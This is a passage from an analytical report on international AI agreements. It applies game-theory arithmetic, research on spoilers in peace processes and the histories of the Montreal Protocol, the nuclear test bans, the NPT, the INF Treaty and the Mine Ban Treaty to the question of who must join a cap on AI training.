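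Whether governments are in this position depends on how great they think the danger is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a state well ahead in the race, which would refuse a treaty if it thought victory likely and valuable enough, and catastrophe unlikely enough. Suppose the treaty is worth 1 to the leader, winning the race is worth 1.5, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.2 before accounting for catastrophe. The treaty is then the better choice if the leader puts the risk of catastrophe above one in six. If the leader thinks the risk is lower, the state that is behind can offer concessions to make the treaty worth more to it.

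One government may thus see an assurance problem while the other sees a race worth winning. In that case, assurances alone will not bring the second government into an agreement. Someone has to persuade it that the danger is real, change its incentives or deny it the means to race. Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes this harder, because each state can believe that going slightly further will not cause disaster.

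The two problems often occur together. Barrett argues in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* that countries hold back from cutting emissions partly because they hope to free-ride and partly because they lack assurance that others will act. An AI agreement could face both problems, with small states hoping to leave safety measures to the large ones, and large states unsure whether the other large states will act.

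### How numbers reduce reliability

If one failure is enough to ruin an agreement, each additional capable party makes failure more likely. Suppose each party complies 95% of the time, independently of the others. Two parties will both comply about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), but ten will all comply only about 60% of the time. For all ten to comply 90% of the time, each would have to comply about 99% of the time.

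The doubt also reinforces itself. In the assurance example, restraint is worthwhile only if the chance that all nine others comply is above 35%. If each partner is 95% likely to comply, that chance is 63%, so restraint is still worthwhile. If each is 89% likely to comply, it falls to about 35%, and a slightly more pessimistic state will give up. With the same payoffs and a single partner, restraint would be worthwhile even if that partner were just over 35% likely to comply.

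However, governments' choices are not independent. Governments watch each other, so one violation can set off several more. A discovery that made dangerous training much cheaper would tempt all of them at once, while good inspections would make them all more reliable. If each of the ten still complies 95% of the time, the chance that all ten comply ranges from 95%, if their failures always coincide, to 50%, if no two ever fail at the same time and their separate 5% risks add up. The 60% figure lies between these extremes and is only a rough guide.

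Negotiators can improve these odds by reducing the number of actors who can cause the harm, for example by restricting access to chips. Leaving an unreliable state out of the treaty doesn't help, because if it can cause the harm, it is still one of the ten.

### Breadth and depth

Leaving states out could still help in another way, because the remaining members can agree to more. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 that agreements that start with few members tend to become deeper than those that start with many, meaning that their members change their behaviour more.

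Gilligan explains the reasoning with an example in which eleven states, ordered from the strictest to the most lenient on pollution, vote on one limit for all members. If all eleven join, a majority will settle on the limit that the sixth state wants. If only the five strictest join, they will settle on the much tighter limit that the third state wants, but the other six states will go on polluting as they like.

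He attributes the trade-off to the assumption that every member must accept the same limit. In his example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty with separate limits for all five reduces the total to 2.18, even though the fifth state only has to cut to 1.34. If the other four exclude it, the total is 3.47. Three of the four then emit 0.33 each instead of 0.11, because the fifth state's concession had made them willing to cut more.

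Gilligan acknowledges a weakness in the reply, which is that in his model no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it. Without that rule, the fifth state would rather stay outside and let the others cut, as Barrett's outsiders do. Flexible terms remove one reason for excluding reluctant states, but they don't make those states want to join.

How well Gilligan's solution suits AI depends on the kind of harm. If harm from accidents or cyberattacks adds up gradually, a laxer limit for one state is better than no limit for it. But if a model above some level of capability endangers everyone, allowing one state to exceed that level defeats the agreement's purpose. The limit would then have to be the same for all states, and negotiators could vary only other terms, such as payments, reporting duties or access to shared research.

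Thompson and Verdier explain in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single agreement for all states gives some of them more incentive than they need to comply, while separate deals tailored to each state require much more negotiation. The extra work is modest with two or three AI powers but would be large with a hundred governments.

Other research suggests that breadth and depth conflict less than a simple trade-off implies. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that depth has several dimensions, so a treaty can be demanding in one respect and easy in another. An AI agreement could, for instance, set precise reporting rules without capping anything. The trade-off may also depend on timing. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade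 agreements*, argue that it is present when a large group of states concludes its first trade agreement, and expect it to be absent in follow-up agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that a coalition can start small and grow large if its members cooperate only partly. Starting with only a few AI powers therefore need not exclude the others permanently, although trade and environmental agreements are imperfect guides to a technology that changes this fast.

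### Consent at home

All these models treat a state as a single actor. This is misleading because, as the political scientist Robert Putnam described in 1988, a negotiator bargains with the foreign government and, at the same time, with the people at home whose approval the deal needs. Putnam called the set of agreements those people would accept the "win-set". A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

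Suppose the United States and China are bargaining over how many inspections a year each large data centre must allow. If the Senate insists on at least four and the Chinese leadership will accept at most six, any number from four to six can work. If the senators whose votes are needed insist on at least eight, no deal is possible, even if the two delegations like each other's proposals. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but a successor can drop it more easily, so the other side will trust it less.

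A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who may get better terms by truthfully saying that the Senate will refuse anything weaker. A negotiator without that constraint may make the same claim falsely. Foreigners have trouble telling whether such claims are true, particularly in China's case, because its ministries and party bodies settle their disagreements largely out of view.

Putnam distinguished deliberate cheating from "involuntary defection", in which a government means to keep its word but can't get the domestic support it needs. *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements* (2020) models a related gap between those who decide to join an agreement and the agents who later choose how much the country will emit. In an AI agreement, a president might make the promise while a regulator, an army command or a company decides what happens in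 the data centre. A negotiator who asks them before the text is final what they can accept is more likely to learn in time if one of them will refuse.

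## What do peace processes show about excluded parties and spoilers?

Some actors set out to make an agreement fail, unlike a government that breaks one because it can't win support at home. Civil wars provide many examples. Between 1989 and 2004, governments and rebel groups signed more than eighty peace agreements, often while other groups went on fighting. Researchers can therefore compare agreements that every armed group signed with those that some groups did not sign.

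### Three types of spoiler

The political scientist Stephen Stedman gave an influential account of these actors in 1997. A slightly different version, *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 2000), defines spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that an emerging peace threatens their power, world view and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Combatants can be spoilers only after at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a deal, because before then there is no deal to undermine.

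Inside spoilers sign the agreement, then comply just enough to look sincere while keeping their military strength. Outside spoilers, who were excluded or chose to stay out, tend to use open violence, such as assassinating moderates.

Stedman also sorts spoilers by what they want and recommends a different response to each type. "Custodians", the outside states and organisations that oversee a peace agreement, can give a spoiler what it asks for (inducement), teach it to follow agreed rules by rewarding and punishing its conduct (socialisation), or punish or weaken it (coercion).

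| Type | What it wants | Response Stedman recommends | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Something specific, such as a share of power or safety for its followers | Inducement, if the other parties can accept the demands | Each reward may prompt a new demand |
| Greedy | More when success looks cheap, less when it looks costly | Long-term socialisation, with coercion to set limits | Concessions alone increase its appetite |
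| Total | All power, with aims that do not change | Force, or going ahead without it | Concessions and empty threats both strengthen it |

A limited spoiler may still fight hard, since its few demands can be non-negotiable. A total spoiler may sign an agreement, but only to gain an advantage.

Stedman calls going ahead without a spoiler the "departing-train" strategy. The United Nations used it in Cambodia against the Khmer Rouge, which had signed a peace agreement in 1991 and then refused to disarm. The UN kept to its election timetable, moved its peacekeepers to protect the vote and got China and Thailand, the group's patrons, to support the election. The vote took place in May 1993, and the Khmer Rouge declined afterwards. But the strategy had made the UN dependent on the party that ran most of the country, and that party intimidated and killed opponents during the campaign. When it lost,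 it used violence to get more power than its votes had earned, and the UN accepted the result.

### Mozambique and Angola

In October 1992 the government of Mozambique made peace with RENAMO, a guerrilla movement that South Africa had trained and that was notorious for killing civilians. RENAMO soon stalled, and once boycotted the peace process for three months.

Aldo Ajello, the UN's representative, learned from the mediators that RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, badly wanted recognition as a nationalist who had fought for democracy. Leaders of neighbouring countries began to receive him as one. Italy also gave Ajello a $15 million fund to help turn RENAMO into a political party, and he could make the payments depend on its compliance. RENAMO needed the money because, unlike rebels elsewhere, it had no diamonds or timber to sell.

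The rewards kept RENAMO in the process, but Dhlakama kept asking for more. In October 1993 Ajello threatened that the UN would leave. The threat worked for a while, but as the election approached, no one believed that the UN would spend $800 million and then leave before the vote. When RENAMO tried to boycott the election in October 1994, Zimbabwe and South Africa warned Dhlakama that they would not accept any obstruction, while the UN and the United States promised to investigate any alleged fraud. RENAMO took part, accepted defeat and entered parliament.

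Angola had a similar agreement but a far worse outcome. The government and the rebel movement UNITA signed it in May 1991. Both expected to win the election, so neither would agree to share power after it. Both still had armies when the country voted in September 1992. President Eduardo dos Santos received about 49.5% and UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, 40%, so the rules required a second round. Savimbi claimed fraud, although international observers had found none, and went back to war.

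Officials in Washington, who had supported Savimbi for years, thought he only wanted a better deal, and pressed the Angolan government to share power with him. American diplomats in Angola thought he wanted the whole country, and recommended an ultimatum backed by the threat of force. The offer of a share of power encouraged him to keep fighting. By the time he returned to negotiations in November 1993, 300,000 people had died. The government's army had by then recovered the lost territory, the United States had recognised the government and the UN had imposed sanctions.

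### Can anyone know a spoiler's type in time?

The political scientists Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major object that a spoiler's type often becomes clear only afterwards. Observers call a leader a total spoiler because he rejected peace, and then use that label to explain the rejection. Greenhill and Major put more weight on capabilities, meaning whether a party can expect to gain by breaking the agreement.

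Stedman's cases partly support this objection. Savimbi had a disciplined army and income from diamonds, while Dhlakama had a few thousand soldiers in reserve and no independent income. That difference could explain much of what happened without reference to character. Stedman's classification is also inconsistent. He lists UNITA as greedy, yet writes that Savimbi saw the conflict in all-or-nothing terms, which he treats as the mark of a total spoiler.

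Stedman can reply with evidence from the time. One of Savimbi's senior aides defected and told the Americans about a plan to seize the country in a quick offensive. Two months before the election, Savimbi told officials in Washington that his generals believed a surprise attack would succeed. This is a fair answer for Angola, though such signs are easier to spot once the outcome is known. Until late that summer, the United States and the UN had worried more about the government's intentions than about Savimbi's.

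Custodians can also choose measures that work even if they misjudge a spoiler's type. If they pay in small instalments, each tied to a completed step, they lose little if the recipient turns out to be greedy. Disarming both sides before an election helps against every type of spoiler. Stedman and his critics would give much the same advice on these measures.

Testing a spoiler with threats is more dangerous. In Rwanda in 1994, the UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless the parties carried out their peace agreement. President Juvénal Habyarimana gave in on 6 April and was assassinated that night. A UN departure was no punishment for the Hutu extremists outside the agreement, who then began the genocide that killed more than 800,000 people.

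### Do agreements fail when they leave parties out?

The Rwandan extremists were excluded because the main rebel movement vetoed a role for them in the new government, although the United States and France wanted to include them. Stedman thinks inclusion would not have satisfied a total spoiler, and that the real mistake was excluding the extremists without a plan to protect everyone else. Statistical studies of many wars can show whether exclusion usually has such effects.

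Including every party can make a settlement harder to reach. Cunningham (2006), in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, uses monthly data to test whether wars last longer when they have more veto players, meaning actors who must approve a settlement. He argues that they might because fewer agreements satisfy everyone, the parties know less about one another, alliances shift, and each party has a reason to hold out for a better offer. His later book, *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars*, covers more than 200 civil wars since the Second World War. A war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two, according to *The effects of veto players on conflict severity, genocide, and the duration of peace* (Cunningham, 2012).

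*Blocking Resolution* (Cunningham, 2010) finds that civil wars last substantially longer when outside states intervene to pursue their own agenda.

The alternative to including every party is a partial deal. Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, studied 82 agreements in 40 conflicts after the Cold War and measured how long peace lasted before fighting again killed at least 25 people in a year. She used a Cox model, which estimates how each factor raises or lowers the risk of an event over time.

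When some rebel groups stayed outside a deal, the risk of renewed fighting somewhere in the conflict was 84% higher than under a deal that included them all. Most of the added risk seems to come from the groups that had not signed, which were twice as likely to return to fighting as signatories. Nilsson estimates roughly eight years of peace for a typical signatory and two for a non-signatory, though she calls these figures indicative.

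The signatories, however, were no more likely to fight one another after a partial deal. The estimated risk was 25% lower, but that difference could be due to chance. In the Philippines, for instance, the government and the Moro National Liberation Front kept the peace they made in 1996 while two other groups fought on. Nilsson's explanation is that signatories know who is missing when they sign and allow for the trouble the outsiders will cause.

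Her evidence for this is weaker than it may seem. She tested whether continued fighting by outsiders made signatories more likely to break their own peace, and estimated a 4.5% increase in risk. But that estimate rests on only 33 returns to fighting, and her figures imply a rough 95% interval from a fall of about 60% to a rise of more than 150%. The study therefore can't rule out a large effect of outsiders' violence on signatories.

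### Does civil society make peace last?

Churches, trade unions, women's organisations and human rights groups can seldom restart a war, but they may still help an agreement last. *Anchoring the Peace* (Nilsson, 2012) is the first statistical study of the question. According to a summary by the peacebuilding organisation Conciliation Resources, 28 of the 83 agreements it covers, from 40 civil wars between 1989 and 2004, included civil society. The risk that peace between the signatories would break down was 64% lower after those 28 agreements, even when Nilsson accounted for economic development and the length and intensity of the war.

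Nilsson counted civil society as included in an agreement if civil society groups had helped to draft it or if the text merely gave them a role afterwards. Of the 28 agreements that met this definition, 22 also included political parties, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. She found that peace was more likely to last when both were involved, and that civil society made a particularly large difference to overall peace in non-democratic societies.

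Since 2011, Thania Paffenholz's comparative project, *Broadening Participation*, has examined how and under which conditions different actors take part in peace negotiations and influence them, according to IPTI (2014), a research group at the Graduate Institute in Geneva. It follows an earlier project of in-depth case studies, which assessed how well civil society performed seven peacebuilding functions in four phases of conflict. Such case studies can show whether a group changed a clause or only attended, which a yes-or-no variable for inclusion can't. Cuhadar and Druckman's *Let the people speak!* falls between these two methods, comparing several forms of civil society inclusion across fifty agreements. It builds on an earlier study in which fair procedure in the negotiations was a key predictor of lasting peace.

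### Why the numbers do not prove that inclusion works

Negotiators don't choose participants at random. They may find it easier to admit more groups when a conflict is already easier to settle, and peace would probably have lasted in those conflicts whoever took part.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 100 agreements, half in easy conflicts, where 20% fail, and half in hard ones, where 60% fail. Civil society takes part in 40 of the easy cases and 10 of the hard ones, and makes no difference to the outcome. Of the 50 agreements with civil society, 14 fail (8 easy and 6 hard). Of the 50 without it, 26 fail (2 easy and 24 hard). Inclusion appears to cut failures by almost half, even though it has no effect.

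Researchers can correct for differences they can measure, as Nilsson did with the intensity of the war, but trust between leaders and exhaustion with the fighting are harder to measure. A strong civil society may also make inclusion look more effective than it is. Limdal, in *Civil society protests and inclusive peace talks*, finds that non-violent protest can help make talks inclusive. A society able to organise such protests may also be better at holding its leaders to a peace agreement, regardless of who took part in the talks.

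The bias could also run the other way. If mediators invite extra groups to rescue talks that are going badly, the statistics will understate the benefit of inclusion. Exclusion may also help some negotiations by streamlining them, as Wanis-St. John and Kew (2008) accept in *Civil Society and Peace Negotiations*.

The gap between signatories and non-signatories raises the same difficulty. A rebel group that plans to keep fighting is less likely to sign, so some of the six extra years of peace probably reflect what the signatories already intended. Nilsson acknowledges that it would be a problem if the same factor led groups both to sign and to keep the peace. She suggests comparing conflicts with and without settlements to learn whether a partial agreement is better than none.

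### Who could spoil an AI agreement?

Stedman's definition of a spoiler requires violence, which would exclude nearly everyone who might wreck an AI agreement. Other scholars use the word more broadly. An article summarised by GSDRC, a research service on development, defines spoilers as groups and tactics that actively hinder, delay or undermine a settlement by various means, and says they can include governments. This broader definition suits AI better, as long as it still requires an intention to obstruct.

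If the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power used to train a single model, four kinds of actor outside the negotiations could undermine the agreement. The types below are informed guesses, since no such agreement exists to observe.

| Actor | Probable type | What might change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A developer outside the agreement | Greedy, if it wants the customers its restrained rivals give up | Access to markets in return for compliance, and loss of chips or customers otherwise |
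| A state hosting uncontrolled computing capacity | Limited, if it mainly wants investment and technology | A share of the benefits, on condition that it reports or restricts large training runs |
| Domestic opponents in a signatory state | Limited if they object to particular terms, total if they reject any limit | Changes to the terms, or a majority large enough to proceed without them |
| Publishers of open-weight models | Often not spoilers at all, because they release models for commercial or scientific reasons | Agreed rules before release, and an exemption for less capable models |

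A developer's spoiler type could change as the agreement took effect. If the leading companies slowed down, a company that had been content with a small market might see a chance to overtake them. Stedman expects a greedy spoiler to behave this way when larger goals become easier to pursue. A developer convinced that the first superintelligent system would give it lasting dominance would be closer to a total spoiler, and offering it market access would do little to satisfy it.

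A host state may resemble a spoiler's patron more than a spoiler. Thailand supported the Cambodian election, but some of its generals illegally traded timber and gems with the Khmer Rouge, and the government was unwilling to control them. A government could sincerely sign an AI agreement while local data centres kept renting chips to anyone who paid. Others' leverage over such states depends largely on the control of chips.

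Domestic opponents need different treatment, and coercing them would be indefensible, because most of them do nothing wrong. A senator who votes against a treaty, or a campaigner who calls it too weak, is taking part in politics. A government can call such people "spoilers" to avoid answering their criticism.

A publisher of an open-weight model may be indifferent to the agreement and still defeat it with one release. Nobody can recall the copies, so inducement and socialisation can work only before publication.

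A signatory could also be a spoiler. A government that secretly trained a forbidden model while attending every meeting would be doing what Stedman expects of inside spoilers. The United States and China would also depend on each other, as the UN depended on Cambodia's ruling party. Either might overlook the other's violation because a public accusation could end the agreement.

### Where the comparison with armed groups fails

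The UN could act as custodian in Mozambique because it was not a party to the war and had money, troops and recognition to offer. The United States and China would supervise an agreement between themselves, and no outside body has comparable leverage over either of them. Stedman's strategies are therefore more useful against smaller outsiders than against the two main parties.

Violations would also be harder to detect. A return to war is obvious, and researchers can count the dead, but a forbidden training run might look like any other activity in a data centre. The developer could already have the model by the time others found out. A developer that stops training also keeps what it has built, while rebels who hand in their weapons lose at least some of their ability to fight.

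Most parties outside an AI agreement would be running ordinary businesses. The Khmer Rouge had caused the deaths of nearly two million people, which helped the UN find support for isolating it. It would be harder to assemble a coalition to punish a company for training a large model in a country where that is legal, because most governments would not see it as a crime.

Nilsson's encouraging result about partial deals may not carry over to AI either. It depends on signatories knowing in advance who the outsiders are, and her main analysis leaves out groups that emerged after an agreement. A new AI developer could become dangerous within a few years of signature. An outsider's progress would also put direct pressure on the signatories, who would fall behind for as long as they complied.

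Two governments that warn each other about AI incidents benefit even if a third refuses to join, much as Manila and the Moro National Liberation Front benefited from their own peace. But if one uncontrolled AI system could harm everyone, the closer parallel is Nilsson's measure of peace in the whole conflict, not just among the signatories. Partial deals did worse on that measure.

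## What do arms control and environmental treaties show about participation?

Treaties are easier to compare than peace agreements because each has a clause specifying who must ratify it before it takes effect. The nine cases range from a missile treaty between two governments to a test ban that is not in force because some of the 44 states it names have not ratified it. One of the nine, the protocol on biological weapons, was never signed.

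| Treaty | Whose consent it needed | Who stayed out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | France and China | In force within about two months, while both outsiders kept testing in the atmosphere |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The same three and 40 others | France and China until 1992; India, Israel and Pakistan throughout | Nine states have nuclear weapons today |
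| INF Treaty, 1987 | The United States and the Soviet Union | China | Nearly 2,700 missiles destroyed, then collapse in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Eleven states with two-thirds of consumption | China and India at first | Both joined by 1992, and membership became almost universal |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any 65 states | Egypt, Israel and North Korea | Members finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023 |
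| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | 44 named states | Nine of the 44 | Not in force, though tests are rare |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Any 40 states | The United States, Russia, China and India | Wide acceptance, then withdrawals by five European members |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | All the negotiating states, by consensus | The United States | Abandoned |
| Nuclear prohibition treaty, 2017 | Any 50 states | All nine nuclear-armed states | In force since 2021, with no warheads given up |

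### How the Montreal Protocol grew

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, especially chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics. Its first version required industrialised members to halve their CFC production and consumption by 1998. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the treaty could take effect once eleven states had ratified it, if they accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the restricted chemicals in 1986.

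The rule gave some countries far more weight than others, though it named none. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) includes consumption figures for twenty markets, counting the European Community as one. In 1986 the United States accounted for about 32% of their combined total and the Community for 30%. If either had stayed out, nearly everyone else would have had to ratify to reach two-thirds, and if both had, reaching it would have been impossible. China's share was 4% and India's 0.2%, so the protocol could take effect without them.

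It could not have succeeded without them for long. By 1994 the industrialised countries had cut their consumption steeply while China's had almost doubled, raising China's share of the twenty-market total to about 35%. An AI agreement could use a similar entry rule based on shares of the world's AI chips, but the figures would go out of date even faster.

Members used trade to put pressure on non-members. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force. Later they also had to refuse products, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, that contained the main CFCs. They considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, but dropped this in 1993, partly because CFC solvents leave no detectable trace in the electronics they clean. A trade ban on AI services would face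 the same difficulty, since a customer can rarely tell from a model's answers how its developer trained it.

Non-members that submitted data showing they obeyed the limits could be exempt from the import bans. Taiwan, which could not join, cut its CFC use anyway to avoid trade restrictions. Members could therefore get compliance from a government that was politically unable to sign. Taiwan's inability to join would also be a problem for an AI agreement.

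The OECD judges that South Korea is perhaps the most important country that the trade measures brought in. Its production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates also put its costs of adapting far above the aid it could expect. But its electronics industry exported goods worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the trade provisions threatened its access to American and European markets. South Korea joined in 1992. The OECD lists several other possible motives, including public concern about the ozone layer and a ten-year grace period for developing countries, so the trade threat may not have been decisive. Brack adds that the negotiators later disagreed about which of the trade ban's two aims mattered more, attracting members or stopping production from moving to non-member countries.

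China and India held out for money. The trade threat probably frightened them less than it did South Korea, because they had huge home markets. In London in June 1990, members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. They set it at $160 million for three years, plus $80 million to cover China and India. Developing countries got half the seats on the fund's executive committee. A contested decision needed two-thirds of the votes in each half, so donors could not run the fund alone.

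The Chinese and Indian delegations promised to recommend the amended text to their governments, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). China announced a year later that it would join (Hansard, 1991), and India joined in 1992.

UNEP's attendance list for the London meeting shows that about twenty developing countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Nigeria, were already members, so the OECD's account exaggerates in stating that very few apart from Mexico had joined by then. The grace period and the trade provisions, or the prospect of aid, were evidently enough for many countries. The fund mattered most for the two large countries that could most easily stay out. Once those two had committed, the market open to non-members shrank, and joining became more attractive for the rest. This is the good outcome of the coordination game that Barrett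 and Dannenberg describe.

The price of giving up CFCs was low. In 1987, American goods and services involving CFCs were worth about $28 billion a year, and many companies later replaced the chemicals more cheaply than they had predicted. A government that expected advanced AI to decide its economic and military future would want far more than a share of $240 million to limit its AI development.

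### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont, an American chemical company, sold about half of the CFCs in the United States and 27% of those in the world in 1985, according to Smith (1998). It had led the industry's opposition to further controls. In a position statement, DuPont explained that it had expected any ozone loss to be gradual enough to allow time to finish the research before regulating. In 1986 it endorsed international limits on CFC emissions. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, credits the company with single-handedly destroying the industry's united front.

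Scientists had reported a dramatic loss of ozone over Antarctica the year before, but DuPont also had commercial reasons to change its mind. Dialogue Earth notes that the company had patented a process for making the leading CFC substitute in 1980, and argues that the prospect of selling substitutes made it easier for DuPont to accept regulation. But in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), the policy scholar Edward Parson argues that the crucial advances, which showed that the alternatives would work, all came after governments had decided to cut CFCs by half.

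DuPont's spending mostly supports Parson's account. Smith reports that the company spent nothing on developing substitutes in the early 1980s and made a concerted effort only in 1988, after governments had signed the protocol. Still, a company with a promising substitute had less to fear from limits than one without, so the patent may help explain why DuPont acted before its competitors.

DuPont's support also had limits. In early 1988, several US senators asked the company to stop making CFCs, and its chairman refused because he saw no scientific need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". Three weeks later, DuPont announced that it would stop. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, it changed course after an international team of scientists reported larger ozone losses than expected. DuPont was still making some CFCs in 1995 and said the US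 government had asked it to.

Governments did not need every producer to agree to the treaty, and they signed it even though the French company Atochem opposed it until the negotiations ended. But they needed companies to develop the alternatives, which gave those companies influence over how the treaty evolved. Falkner writes that DuPont expanded production of HCFCs, substitutes that damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do, while its British rival ICI moved more decisively to HFCs, which contain no chlorine. European governments, apart from France, then pressed for an early end to some of these transitional chemicals, while the United States, which had been the stricter side in the mid-1980s, was more lenient.

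CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, and the company hoped to sell its customers substitutes. A frontier developer would find it harder to accept a cap on training, because more capable models are its main business and it has no substitute ready.

### Two test bans

American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the partial test ban treaty of 1963 in less than two weeks. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left out underground tests because the negotiators could not agree on inspections. The treaty entered into force once the three governments had ratified it.

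France and China refused to join. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty was still useful without them because radioactive fallout adds up, and the United States and the Soviet Union had produced most of it. It did much less to slow the arms race, since both countries moved their tests underground and carried out more after 1963 than before. Three governments could agree quickly partly because they could replace the tests they gave up with underground ones.

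The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It can enter into force only 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, these are the states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Britain, China and Russia insisted on a rule that would include India, Israel and Pakistan, which were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and could build nuclear weapons or already had them.

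The entry-into-force provision antagonised India, one of the states it was meant to bring in. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* records that India had strong misgivings about it, considered it unprecedented and refused to join a consensus on the text. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Thirty years after its adoption, the test ban treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists five states that have signed but not ratified (the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel) and three that have not signed (India, Pakistan and North Korea). The ninth is Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty has been ratified by 179 states, including Tonga in the summer of 2026, but Tonga's ratification brought it no closer to entering into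 force because Tonga is not one of the 44.

With such a long list, even slight reluctance can stop a treaty. If each of 44 states were 98% likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance that all would ratify would be only about 41%. Governments also wait for each other. Some states have linked their ratification to that of the United States, where the Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48 in 1999. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia cited the US failure to ratify when it revoked its own ratification.

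Yet nuclear testing has almost stopped. Of more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, fewer than twelve took place in the past three decades. The treaty probably contributed, but the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing by the end of 1992, before the negotiations began. In late 2025 Washington and Moscow both threatened to resume testing, so the restraint may not last. The treaty's preparatory organisation has built a monitoring system that can detect explosions anywhere in the world, but on-site inspections, which could help settle accusations of secret tests, cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

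Even then, a member could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026). An AI treaty would almost certainly need a similar clause to attract the major powers, but six months is long enough for developers to release a new generation of models.

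### The Non-Proliferation Treaty without France and China

The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, after Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it. It recognises a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if that state had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. France and China met this condition, so they could join at any time and keep their arsenals, and both joined in 1992.

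The treaty could work without them because it relied mainly on countries such as Sweden, Japan and West Germany agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepting inspections. Those countries' security depended much more on what the United States, the Soviet Union and their own neighbours did than on whether France signed. France also announced in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a member.

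However, France and China could do real harm as suppliers while they were outside the treaty. In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell plants for separating plutonium, a material for bombs, to South Korea and Pakistan, and dropped the sales only under American pressure. France did cooperate on exports long before it joined the treaty, and in 1975 it began meeting with the other main nuclear exporters in London to agree on common rules for sales. China had no such arrangement, and American officials later concluded that it had helped Pakistan design a bomb.

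An AI agreement meant mainly to keep very capable models from spreading could likewise start without a state that already had them, though that state would still have to restrain its exports. An agreement to cap the most advanced training runs would have to include that state, because it would be one of the few actors able to break the cap.

### Did China's absence end the INF Treaty?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 1987 most of the missiles that worried either country were in Europe or the Soviet Union, so a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union made sense. The treaty did not bind China, which built the same kinds of missile. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's missile force would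 violate the treaty if China were a member.

When Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, he complained about Russia and about China, which was not a party. Sixteen days after the treaty ended in August 2019, the American military tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. The defence secretary had already expressed interest in placing such missiles in Asia. Russia had also complained about countries outside the treaty. In 2007 it and the United States had jointly called on other countries to accept the same limits, without success.

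The United States' official reason for leaving was that Russia had tested a forbidden cruise missile. It had made this accusation since 2014, and its NATO allies eventually endorsed it, but Russia denied it. The treaty had also lasted more than thirty years without China, and American forces could already threaten the same targets from ships and aircraft. The dispute with Russia therefore seems to have ended the treaty, since Washington would have found it much harder to justify leaving without the alleged violation. China's absence seems to have made the treaty less worth saving, and Washington might have tried longer to bring Russia back into compliance if it had not been concerned about China's missiles.

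A third country's progress could have the same effect on an AI limit between two governments. The limit might last for years, until one of them was looking for a reason to leave.

### Can norms spread without the main powers?

Canada and a group of mostly smaller states concluded the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997 without the United States, Russia, China or India. More than 160 states eventually joined. Members destroyed tens of millions of stored anti-personnel mines, legal trade in them almost stopped, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013.

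Some countries outside the treaty also changed their behaviour. The United States, for example, has rarely used anti-personnel mines since 1991. But it stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the norm's influence is hard to separate from a policy change already under way.

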